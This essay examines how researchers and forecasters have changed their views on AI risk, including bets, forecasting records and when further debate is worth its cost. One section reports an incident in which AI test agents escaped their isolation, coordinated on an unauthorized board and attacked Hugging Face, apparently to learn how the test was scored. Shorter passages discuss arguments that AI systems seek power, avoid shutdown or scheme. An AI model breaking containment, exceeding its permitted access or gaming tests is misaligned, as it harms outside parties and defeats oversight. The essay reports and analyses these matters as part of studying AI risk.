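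In 2013 Karnofsky moved to San Francisco, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues either had no interest in AI risk or were afraid of looking unserious, and that few had concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, it got a lot of favorable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read didn't persuade him, and none of the AI researchers among the critics used his distinction between tools and agents. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, he decided that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

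Karnofsky already knew the book's arguments, and it was the book's reception that changed his mind. Suppose, using figures that are not his, that he had been 80% sure that experts had a decisive counterargument, and thought that if they did, there was a 70% chance a famous book would provoke one of them to publish it. When nobody did, his confidence should have fallen to about 55%, and then to about 26% after a conference that had the same chance of drawing out the counterargument but didn't. A skeptic could say that experts who find an idea silly don't write rebuttals or attend conferences about it, however famous the book. If so, their silence is much weaker evidence than Karnofsky thought.

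New evidence about the technology also influenced him. He learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, and concluded that it might make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning also seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, and his idea of a safe tool depended on people being able to check this. He didn't abandon the idea of tools, but he came to think it was more likely to fail.

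Karnofsky's circle had changed too. The people who first told him about MIRI belonged to what became the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. As he came to think better of them, he became more willing to believe that the arguments they took seriously were sound. An unfriendly reader could say that he moved to San Francisco and adopted his friends' opinions. His account can't rule this out, although to his credit, he supplies the evidence for it. He also quotes what he wrote in June 2014, a month before *Superintelligence* appeared, when he already guessed that people were neglecting the problem rather than ignoring it for good reasons. So the book's reception sped up a change that had already begun.

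Readers can check his memory against the many things he wrote at the time. In the 2012 post, the distinction between tools and agents takes up many paragraphs. The lack of endorsements comes later, under doubts about MIRI's competence, where he reasons that an organization with such important claims should have been able to win more support if it argued well. The lack of endorsements becomes the main sign that experts were holding back strong counterarguments only in the 2016 account, which presents the tool idea as his best guess at what those counterarguments were. The two versions are compatible, but a MIRI supporter who had refuted the tool idea in 2012 would have expected him to change his mind, while by his later account he would probably have kept suspecting that a better counterargument existed.

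A single endorsement didn't change Karnofsky's mind either. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who supported MIRI, quoted to him a Google researcher who had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). A year later, Karnofsky still listed the lack of impressive endorsements among his reasons.

### Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio

Hinton and Bengio had known about the arguments for years and changed their minds within months of each other. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, and no longer did. He gave *MIT Technology Review* his reasons. He had always assumed artificial neural networks were a poor imitation of the brain. But the largest language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with roughly 100 trillion in a brain, and they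 knew far more than any one person. He concluded that their way of learning might be better than ours. Copies of a digital model can also learn from different data and share the results immediately, which people can't.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and that he and others now thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. In an essay a month later, he wrote that this was hard to accept because it meant questioning the value of his own work, and he thought the same discomfort kept other researchers from facing the problem.

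In both cases, the new evidence was about how soon AI might surpass people. Nothing ChatGPT or GPT-4 did in early 2023 showed that a more intelligent system would seize power. On that question, Hinton and Bengio relied on arguments they could have accepted ten years earlier but hadn't considered urgent. Like the passenger in Carlsmith's river example, someone in their position could report a higher risk without thinking any differently about alignment.

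Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, saw the same models and wasn't alarmed. He is as well qualified as they are, so the evidence can't have been so strong that every expert had to respond as they did. He doubted that language models were on the way to human-level intelligence, and if he was right, progress in those models was weak evidence of when human-level intelligence would come.

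Hinton, LeCun and Bengio could all have been influenced by their professional positions. Hinton said he left Google so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. That may explain why he spoke up when he did, but not what he came to believe. LeCun worked for Meta. Bengio had no AI company to defend, but he did have his life's work, and he said this made him reluctant to accept the conclusion he eventually reached.

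### Alex Turner and Matthew Barnett

Others have become less convinced by at least part of the case for AI risk. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), the AI researcher Alex Turner and his colleagues gave one of its central arguments a mathematical form. They proved that in many environments, the best strategy for most goals is to keep options open, for instance by avoiding being switched off. By 2023, Turner had written that he sometimes fantasized about retracting the paper, because people used it to predict how real AI systems would behave. The theorems describe optimal strategies, which training may not produce.

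A year later, in *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* (2024), Turner also rejected the argument that training will probably produce a scheming AI because there are more ways to be a schemer than to be honest. He thought counting possibilities gave almost no evidence about what training does, but he didn't conclude that AI was safe.

Argument played a larger part in Turner's change of mind than in the other cases. He knew exactly what his theorems assumed, so he could see where they stopped applying, much as people who fail the card puzzle can see the answer once somebody explains it. He changed his mind even though he had a reason to defend the paper, which was his best-known work. But he revised his view of particular arguments, and that needn't change a person's overall credence much.

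Barnett changed his mind on two questions after GPT-4 came out, and the changes had opposite implications for AI risk. In April 2022, he had offered a public bet against people who expected human-level AI soon. In March 2023, just after GPT-4's release, he conceded early because he thought he would probably lose. Later that year, he argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about specifying human values. Asking him only whether GPT-4 had made him "more worried about AI" would not have revealed both changes.

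These cases don't show which direction is more common. People who publish accounts of changing their minds usually had a public position to reverse, while someone whose estimate of the risk slid from 10% to 2% before they moved on to another subject had no reason to announce it. Campaigners then repeat the cases that suit them, so Hinton's name comes up far more often than Turner's. The reasons people give are also the ones they remember and don't mind admitting, and few would mention a social reason such as being tired of being the only worried person in their group.

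### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

Written forecasts are harder to revise in hindsight. In late 2021, MIRI organized a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him, including Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano expected AI to progress fairly continuously, so people could see much of it coming. Yudkowsky expected progress to be less predictable, with sudden jumps.

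They tried to settle this by looking at history and recent results. In one part of the conversations, between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, MIRI's Rob Bensinger questioned the principle that single innovations almost never have much impact. He argued that whether there is an algorithm that can do science cheaply is a fact about the world, and he didn't see how a general pattern in the history of technology bore on it. In another part, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky wrote that, if true, this looked like "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". Two weeks earlier, he had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. These judgments are hard to assess because each came after the result and depended on what Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view implied.

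Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction to bet on. Yudkowsky had suggested events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as companies spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model, or the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect $10 trillion training runs before the dangerous period either. He was willing to bet on fast growth, but Yudkowsky could collect on that bet only when the end of the world was near. Christiano remarked that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

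Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best high school mathematicians. Christiano published their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the bet as reflecting their different views on how continuous and predictable AI progress is.

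Christiano also wrote that a gold medal would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his credence in a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to about 50%. For his credences to be consistent, failure to win gold had to lower his credence in transformative AI by 2040 to about 23.7% (0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 23.7% is 25%). Silver or bronze would change nothing.

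Christiano also proposed a reward for the winner. Since Yudkowsky considered it twice as likely that an AI would win gold, a medal would earn him one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. A reader objected that a few hours' thought about a math contest shouldn't double anyone's standing, and suggested increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano largely agreed. He called the bet "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in, and said it had little bearing on their original disagreement, which was about whether progress is continuous.

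### The gold medals of 2025

In July 2024, a Google system reached silver-medal level with 28 of 42 points. Under Christiano's rules, he didn't have to update. In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both reported 35 points, the minimum for gold, with their models solving the same five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) recounts that the IMO's president confirmed Google's score, while three former medalists graded OpenAI's answers and the company announced the result itself. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that such results are hard to compare if a company doesn't disclose its method beforehand, since extra time, hints or a choice among many attempts can turn a bronze-level team into a gold-level one.

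On the prediction site Manifold, where people traded on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, some argued that a new model could still qualify by solving the previous year's problems. Christiano narrowed the terms, replying that only the 2025 contest still counted and that the AI had to exist before it. A reader of his original post later reported that the market had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed it.

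He had conceded the bet, but he may not have moved all the way to 40%. He had written that his update would be in the same direction but "somewhat more limited" if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. The sixth problem counted as the hardest under his definition, and neither model solved it, so the outcome he had given a 4% chance did not occur. His starting point of 25% was also more than three years old by then, and predated ChatGPT and everything after it.

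The medals may have revealed little new. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, in which 5 is very easy for an olympiad problem and 50 is brutal. The five problems that the models solved were rated from 5 to 25, and the sixth was rated 50. In only one other year since 2000 had five or more problems been this easy. Google had announced in May that a model had solved a problem rated 30 in an American contest, and its specialized system had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO. With a harder set of problems, equally capable models might have missed gold. In 2022, Christiano had pointed out that an AI with four contests to try might well meet an easy year, and that this possibility accounted for most of his 8%.

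*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* draws the opposite conclusion. Both companies said they had used general-purpose language models without outside tools, and the post argues that this mattered more than the medal. Epoch AI agrees that writing five complete proofs in a single attempt was an advance in reliability. The method impressed people most, but it had no effect on who won the bet because the terms didn't mention how the AI would work.

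Neither man's forecast was very good. Yudkowsky's minimum of 16% was closer, but someone who relied on it would still have bet against a gold medal. One commenter gave 30% in 2022, and another guessed that most people in deep learning would go higher than Yudkowsky. The outcome also didn't settle the original argument. After the medals, a reader wrote of having "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

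### The forecasters' record on AI progress

FRI could run the same check on a larger group, because the 2022 tournament had also asked about the Olympiad. According to FRI's 2025 accuracy check, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. The tournament also asked about three tests of AI systems, on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

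The Olympiad question alone favors the experts by a factor of nearly four, so a person who had trusted the two groups equally should now trust the experts more on the near future of AI. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters must have done better on other subjects.

FRI found no clear relationship between how accurate participants had been on the short-range questions and how much risk they saw in the long run, so the check doesn't show that the people who were more worried about extinction were right. A skeptic may have been wrong to expect slow progress and still have good reasons to think that people would survive fast progress. In the 2023 study, after all, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all mental work by 2100.

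FRI has since asked a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters about their timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, the AI had to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

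In 2022, the superforecasters expected the Olympiad medal five years later than the experts did. By 2026, they expected general AI slightly sooner than the experts. The questions and the people were different, so the comparison can't show how far any one person moved, but the remaining disagreement about extinction is now harder to explain by saying that superforecasters think advanced AI is far away. The comparison also doesn't show that either group has stopped underestimating AI progress. In another 2026 report, FRI said that recent results on AI tests suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating it.

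### The Hugging Face incident and the best shared crux

Some evidence now bears on the 2023 study's best shared crux. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

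This sounds like the kind of event the participants had in mind, and METR was the evaluator named in their question. But the question was about a specific conclusion.

| What the question requires | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group reaches the conclusion by the end of 2030 | METR published findings about one incident |
| The most advanced models can work out how to copy themselves | Agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages and files |
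| They can acquire resources | They broke into a company's systems |
| They can avoid deactivation | By OpenAI's account, it worked out about a week after the attack that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them |
| They can do this outside a controlled setting | The victim was a real company, but the agents were taking part in a test |

These findings don't meet the question's terms. Coordinating hundreds of agents is different from copying a model to new computers, and agents that escape notice for a few days haven't shown that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down. Breaking into a company could be a way of acquiring resources, so a loose reader might count it, but the question's wording was meant to keep people from declaring the crux met on such a loose reading.

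Skeptics can reasonably say they never promised to change their minds over an event like this. LeCun repeated in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French business magazine *Alliancy*. The incident doesn't contradict him, because agents needn't match human intelligence to break into a company. But he also expects engineers to add guardrails as they go, and the incident is some evidence against that, because the agents got out of a test and attacked an outside company.

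An event that falls short of a crux should still change someone's estimate if it makes the crux more likely. In 2023, the median skeptic gave a 1% chance that evaluators would find these abilities by 2030, and said the finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Suppose the incident convinced such a skeptic that the chance of the finding was now 30%. Their estimate should rise immediately to 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 0.1%, or 0.37%. The median concerned participant's estimate would rise by less than two percentage points even if they now thought the finding was certain.

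## When is further discussion not worth its cost?

Around 2017, Nate Soares stopped trying to persuade certain colleagues of his view of AI risk. He explained why in a 2023 post. When he joined the field, almost ten years before writing the post, he had half hoped that two people who disagreed could sit in a room and talk until they agreed. He tried this for years, and estimated that he had spent about 100 hours with Paul Christiano (perhaps as few as 50 or as many as 200), 40 with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. All but Christiano worked at Open Philanthropy. Soares warned that these figures were guesses, because the hours had blurred together in his memory.

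Soares had tried plain argument, discussions with a facilitator, slow written exchanges and live written debate. None resolved old disagreements noticeably faster, and he hadn't seen anyone else do better. His disagreement with Christiano influenced him most. Soares considers Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, and Christiano had put a lot of time into understanding MIRI's views, yet the two had not converged much. Soares therefore saw little hope that an extra hour with someone who knew those views less well would help. He concluded that researchers should pursue whatever work they think is fruitful without settling such disputes first, as long as the work isn't "burning the commons" (harming everyone else's chances).

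Soares gave up only the goal of converging with a smart veteran who has disagreed for years. People regularly tell him that he has convinced them of some central claim about AI, though rarely people whose views are as far from his as Christiano's, and he can't recall ever doing it on purpose. He grants that people with entrenched views still make small shifts, which may add up. He recommends writing down one's beliefs because this refines them and can attract others to the work. He still argues with opponents occasionally, since they expose weak arguments and may have seen a way forward that he has missed.

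Soares adds, fairly, that Christiano should probably see Soares as the entrenched one, and should lower his estimate of what an hour with Soares is worth. The hours of failed discussion would look the same whichever man was right, so they may justify ending the conversation, but not either man's confidence in his own view.

### Replies to Soares

One reader was surprised that so few hours had gone into a critical disagreement about what the reader called the world's most important topic. Twenty hours with Karnofsky, for example, is half a working week. Someone at MIRI replied that others there had also put in many hours. A thousand hours with one person would take much of a year, and Soares could use that time for alignment research, recruiting, or building institutions that can handle dangerous AI. The person at MIRI also thought agreement might come more easily once the field had established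 formal methods, because many of its arguments currently depend on intuition.

Another reader wondered whether Soares had used the right techniques, and asked how many of those hours had followed the double crux procedure and whether anyone had scheduled breaks of several days so that people could change their minds in private without losing face. Soares had invited this kind of challenge, saying that anybody who knew an obvious way to resolve such disagreements should try it.

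In a separate discussion, an alignment researcher described changing their mind in a way that Soares's experience would not have predicted. In early 2022, another researcher's arguments, mostly exchanged in comments on shared documents, persuaded this researcher to abandon a view of alignment developed over four years. The change took two weeks. On another occasion, the same person read a claim in a research paper, asked what evidence there was for it, could think of little, and within about ten minutes dropped an assumption they had held for several years. So entrenched views can change quickly when an argument is new to the person hearing it. Soares and Christiano probably had few new arguments left for each other by their hundredth hour together.

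The site LessWrong later featured Karnofsky's summary of his exchange with Soares. The curator thought it reasonable to doubt that more work of this kind was very valuable, given how long people had already spent on it, but also wrote that it "sure seems scary to me that we still have so many major disagreements". The fear is understandable, because if researchers can't agree on what makes AI dangerous, some of them are probably working on the wrong problem. That is a reason to value a resolution, but the curator's comment doesn't address Soares's pessimism about whether another conversation would produce one.

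A different reader thought the unresolved disputes explained why many machine-learning engineers ignore arguments about AI risk. From a distance, they see a field that has argued about basic matters for years and whose theories have yielded few predictions that differ from what people expect anyway. Someone answered that every science is like this, and quoted the saying that science advances one funeral at a time. The first reader suspected that alignment was worse than most, because its researchers had not even settled what good work looks like, and guessed that in a field at that stage people would eventually discard more than 80% of the output. (A third person pointed out that nobody can study an existential catastrophe by repeated experiment. That helps explain why the disputes last, but an engineer who is deciding what to read won't find the field any more inviting for it.)

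The engineers' inference is only partly sound. Soares described disputes between people who already work on the danger and differ about which research might reduce it. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the research is immature, but not that the danger is small. Still, a layperson elsewhere on LessWrong described being stuck, because any argument for AI risk that had failed to convince experts might contain a flaw that a layperson couldn't see, and so might any argument against it. This person wanted to know why the experts disagreed. Soares and Christiano could help such a reader with one good description of their disagreement, which would take far less than another hundred hours.

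### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 and after

The best-documented long dispute about AI risk, between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, began in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. MIRI later published it as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so fast that it outclasses everything else within weeks or hours.

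According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson and Yudkowsky started out agreeing that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed mainly about the chance that a single AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

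Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to secretly use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world economy. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who realized in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that building better tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few brilliant ones. But Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the minds designing them, whereas an AI could work directly on its own design.

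This stemmed from a disagreement about which concepts to trust. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that a community of researchers had already found useful on related problems, especially in the study of economic growth. By his count, growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky reasoned from his own concept, optimization power, which is a process's ability to hit very small targets among a huge number of possibilities. Evolution has some of it, human engineers have more, and he expected that an AI that redesigned itself would gain far more still. Hanson objected that nobody had tested the concept on more than a handful of events, most of them in the distant past.

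Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person for 90 minutes in June 2011. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated the farming and industrial revolutions as the one true analogy for AI, and that he had "never been able to persuade him otherwise". Hanson replied in 2013 that he claimed only that past transitions offer "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior", and he tried once more to summarize his position. Alignment Forum's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists another post by Hanson in 2014. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later. The podcaster Liron Shapira later debated Hanson, hoping to add a final chapter to the dispute. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, Shapira says he thinks Yudkowsky has "thrown in the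 towel" on debating Hanson again.

Meanwhile, deep learning had supplied evidence that neither man had in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post on LessWrong, searches the 700 pages for predictions that later events could test and finds that Hanson did slightly better. For example, Yudkowsky had expected clever algorithms to matter much more than computing power, and the post treats the last dozen years of AI as evidence against him. Several readers judged the same evidence differently. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have made more progress with today's papers than with today's chips. Another pointed out that Hanson had admired Cyc, a project to type in human knowledge by hand, which is nearly the opposite of what worked. Yudkowsky has conceded elsewhere that deep learning scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than the view he had defended to Hanson implied.

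Readers couldn't even agree on Hanson's current view. One put his probability of doom at under 1%. Another called this a common misconception and reported that he has put it at about 30% within a year of human-level AI, if doom means human extinction. A third concluded that a prediction "might have been astrology the whole time" if people still argue about whether it came true after the facts are in.

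The debate did not bring the two sides to agreement, but people new to the subject still read it, and it gave them two developed ways of thinking about AI progress to compare. Most of that benefit came from the first few months. By contrast, Hanson used part of his 2013 post to correct a description of views he had been explaining since 2008.

### A stopping rule

The two sides of the argument over Soares's post were mostly weighing different things. He stressed how unlikely an opponent was to move, the curator how much was at stake, and others what readers might gain. These belong in one sum. Another hour of discussion is worth having if

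*pV* + *G* + *A* > *C*.

Here *p* is the chance that the hour produces a shift, and *V* is the value of that shift. *G* is the gain to onlookers, *A* is the gain to one's own accuracy, and *C* is the cost of the hour. If Ana measures everything in hours of her other work, *C* is 1.

Suppose she sees a 1% chance that one more hour will move Ben substantially, and would give 40 hours of work to achieve that. The first term is then 0.4 hours. She also expects his objections to improve her own thinking by the equivalent of about 0.2 hours. The total is 0.6 hours, which is less than the hour she would spend, so she should stop. But suppose they publish a transcript, and she would have spent a minute per person to give 120 readers what they get from it. Then *G* is 2 hours, and the total of 2.6 hours exceeds the time she would spend, even if preparing the transcript takes her an extra hour. Publishing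 can therefore make a conversation worthwhile when it otherwise wouldn't be, which fits Soares's advice to keep writing.

The value of shifting Ben's view depends on what he would do differently. If he has no influence on AI and Ana simply finds his view annoying, the value is close to zero. If he decides whether a company releases a system, it could be enormous. Soares draws the same distinction when he makes an exception for work that harms everyone else's chances. Two researchers with rival theories can each pursue their own, but if one's work risks everyone's lives, the other can't treat the disagreement as a difference in research taste and let the work go ahead.

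Ana also has to allow for being wrong. Suppose she gives herself a 70% chance of being closer to the truth than Ben, and thinks that moving him to her view would be worth 40 hours if she is right and do 40 hours' worth of harm if she is wrong. Then *V* is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 40, or 16 hours. A conversation that would move whichever of them was mistaken, and was equally likely to do so in either case, would be worth the full 40. She should therefore care more about finding a discussion that tends to correct whoever is wrong than one she is likely to win.

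### What a hundred failed hours suggest

The hardest number to estimate is *p*. One rough method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has succeeded *s* times in *n* attempts, the rule puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Soares and Christiano had no successes in about 100 hours, which gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the next hour. Soares's range of 50 to 200 hours gives 1.9% to 0.5%.

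The rule assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance *r* of success, and that before the first attempt every value of *r* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, each value has a weight proportional to (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the probability of *n* failures given that value. The average of *r* under these weights is 1/(*n* + 2).

A one percent chance of success in the next hour can be enough to justify continuing. By the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* hours is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 100 failed hours, the chance of success somewhere in the next 100 is therefore 100/201, almost exactly a half. If agreement with Christiano was worth more than 102 hours of Soares's time, then by this rule he should have carried on, even if nobody else learned anything. It might well have been worth that much, since it could have redirected years of work by one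 of them. Taken alone, then, the rule of succession supports the curator's position.

Soares could reply that *V* is smaller than it looks, since he and Christiano can both do useful research without agreeing. He could also argue that *p* is below 1%, which his failed discussions with the other four colleagues would support. The discussions with all five total about 205 hours, which gives an estimate for *p* of 1/207, or about 0.5%, although pooling them assumes that Christiano and Davidson are equally hard to persuade.

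There are better reasons to think *p* is lower. Before any conversation, the rule gives the first hour a 1/2 chance of success, which is too high for two experts who have disagreed for years. If Soares had started with a more realistic estimate of 1 in 200, and been about as unsure of it as the rule allows, 100 failures would have lowered it to 1 in 300. He would then need to value agreement at more than 300 hours.

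It is also doubtful that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour. It probably falls once both people have used their best arguments, but it could rise at first if they need fifty hours to learn each other's vocabulary before either can say anything useful. The rule also treats every hour as a success or a failure, which leaves out the small shifts that Soares says do happen. The result also depends on the unit chosen. If the whole 100 hours counts as one failed attempt, the chance that another 100 will succeed is 1/3 instead of 1/2. Ana can best use the 1% figure as a starting point to adjust, and as a check on anyone who is sure that the next conversation will be different.

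New evidence restarts the count of failed hours, because those hours measured how persuasive the old arguments were. Ana can infer little about the first hour of discussion after GPT-4 from a hundred hours before it. The restart is only partial, because Ben's responses to earlier evidence still count. If five surprising results have failed to change his mind, Ana can apply the rule to those and give the sixth about a 1 in 7 chance of changing it. A new result gives them something new to discuss only if they interpret it differently. If they agree on how strong the evidence is, each can update alone.

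### How soon persuasion stops on Reddit

Large-scale data on the number of exchanges come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion with their reasons and others try to change it. If someone succeeds, the poster replies with a delta symbol and an explanation of what changed. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions from 2013 to 2015. In about 70% of the discussions with at least ten replies from challengers and at least one from the poster, nobody changed the poster's view.

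Tan and colleagues then counted how many replies a challenger wrote in a one-on-one exchange with the poster. Challengers who wrote more than one reply were more likely to succeed than those who left after the first. But only one of the roughly 3,000 challengers who wrote five replies earned a delta, and none of the 129 who wrote six or more did.

The result for five replies is much more reliable than the one for six or more. If the true success rate at six or more were 1%, a group of 129 exchanges would still have no successes more than a quarter of the time. The drop from 3,000 exchanges to 129 is also suspiciously steep. People don't normally all give up at the same point, so something about the site or the data collection may have cut many of the conversations short.

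Posters who are easy to persuade award their delta early and leave the count, so those who remain are the ones four replies failed to move, not people made stubborn by a fifth. Tan and colleagues claim no causal explanation for any of their findings, but a challenger deciding whether to write a fifth reply only needs to know the chance of success after four have failed, which was tiny on this forum.

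Experts who argue about AI risk differ from these posters in several ways. The posters had volunteered to have their minds changed, often about something in which they had no professional stake, such as speed limits. They awarded the delta publicly and immediately, and no one checked a month later whether they still held the new view. Soares and Christiano could probably have covered five replies' worth of argument in a morning. An expert's credence may depend on dozens of considerations that take hours to explain, so the fifth exchange would be too early to end an expert discussion.

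The overall pattern carries over better than the number does. If most shifts come early, a long silence after that point is informative. A poster was also more likely to be persuaded if more people had tried, although each additional challenger added less. When Tan and colleagues compared similar replies to the same post, they found that the successful ones shared a smaller proportion of their content words with the post, perhaps because they brought in new information or a new perspective. So after four failures, Ben may be better off hearing from someone with a different argument than hearing from Ana a fifth time.

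### Is the dispute too deep for argument?

Some philosophers think that argument can't resolve certain disagreements, in which case *p* would be zero from the start. *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) begins with an ordinary quarrel about errands. One person wants to buy the fish last, and the other wants to do the grocery shopping last so the ice cream won't melt. They can argue because they share countless unstated beliefs and preferences, such as that melted ice cream is bad. They also share ways of settling disagreements. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples, for example, can look it up, and Fogelin thinks it is a waste of time to talk to someone whom the record book doesn't convince.

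In a deep disagreement, this background is missing. The parties clash over what Fogelin calls framework propositions, the underlying commitments that determine what counts as a reason. Both may be unbiased, consistent and rigorous, agree on all the facts, and answer every ordinary criticism, and still disagree. In his example of affirmative action quotas, opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too, and no statistic will settle that. He thinks bringing such assumptions into the open doesn't help much, because each is part of a whole system of beliefs and ways of living that support each other. He quotes the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark "At the end of reasons comes persuasion" and concludes that argument can't resolve deep disagreements.

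Fogelin did not count a disagreement as deep just because it was heated or because stubbornness kept it going. He didn't say that deep disagreements are common, and he noted that people who differ deeply on one subject can still reason well together on others.

Even so, the thesis alarmed teachers of critical thinking. *Deep Disagreement Reexamined*, which introduced a set of replies twenty years later, calls his claims "radical and shocking". Feldman makes the most direct objection in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*. Suppose two people disagree about who won the World Series in 1955, and each finds support in an equally trustworthy encyclopedia. Both should suspend judgment until they learn more, which ends their disagreement even though they still don't know who won. Feldman thinks the same holds for framework propositions. A person's total evidence must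 favor such a proposition, count against it, or do neither, so people who compare all their evidence should end up with the same attitude toward it, or the same credence if they think in probabilities.

This shows that a rational resolution may exist, but to reach it Ana and Ben would have to agree on what their evidence supports, and a deep disagreement is partly about that. Suspending judgment also gives them no particular number to agree on. Two baseball fans can leave their question open forever, but a government has to decide what to do about AI while the question is still open.

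Others have tried to make the thesis more precise. The philosopher Larry Wright separates the modest claim that argument can't resolve some disputes from the radical claim that no rational process can. Someone might reasonably change their framework after living with a new technology for ten years, without having lost an argument. Godden, in *Wittgenstein and the logic of deep disagreement*, discusses cases, mostly from Wittgenstein's writing, in which reason helps resolve deep disagreements. Another critic holds that people can argue productively without shared beliefs if they share certain skills and a commitment to certain procedures, which become harder to maintain as their beliefs diverge. Adams (2005), in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*, asks how the parties could tell that their disagreement is deep. This is the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use the thesis as a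 reason to stop. To the parties, a deep disagreement looks just like one in which nobody has found the right argument yet, and if they give up too early they will never learn which it was.

The dispute about AI risk has some of the features Fogelin describes. The two groups in the 2023 study started from different worldviews, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which concepts deserve trust. The two men agreed at the start that deep insights can be powerful compared with crude analogies, and that long-term trends are only weakly suggestive. But they applied these principles in opposite ways, so their general agreement on method didn't give them a shared way to settle the question.

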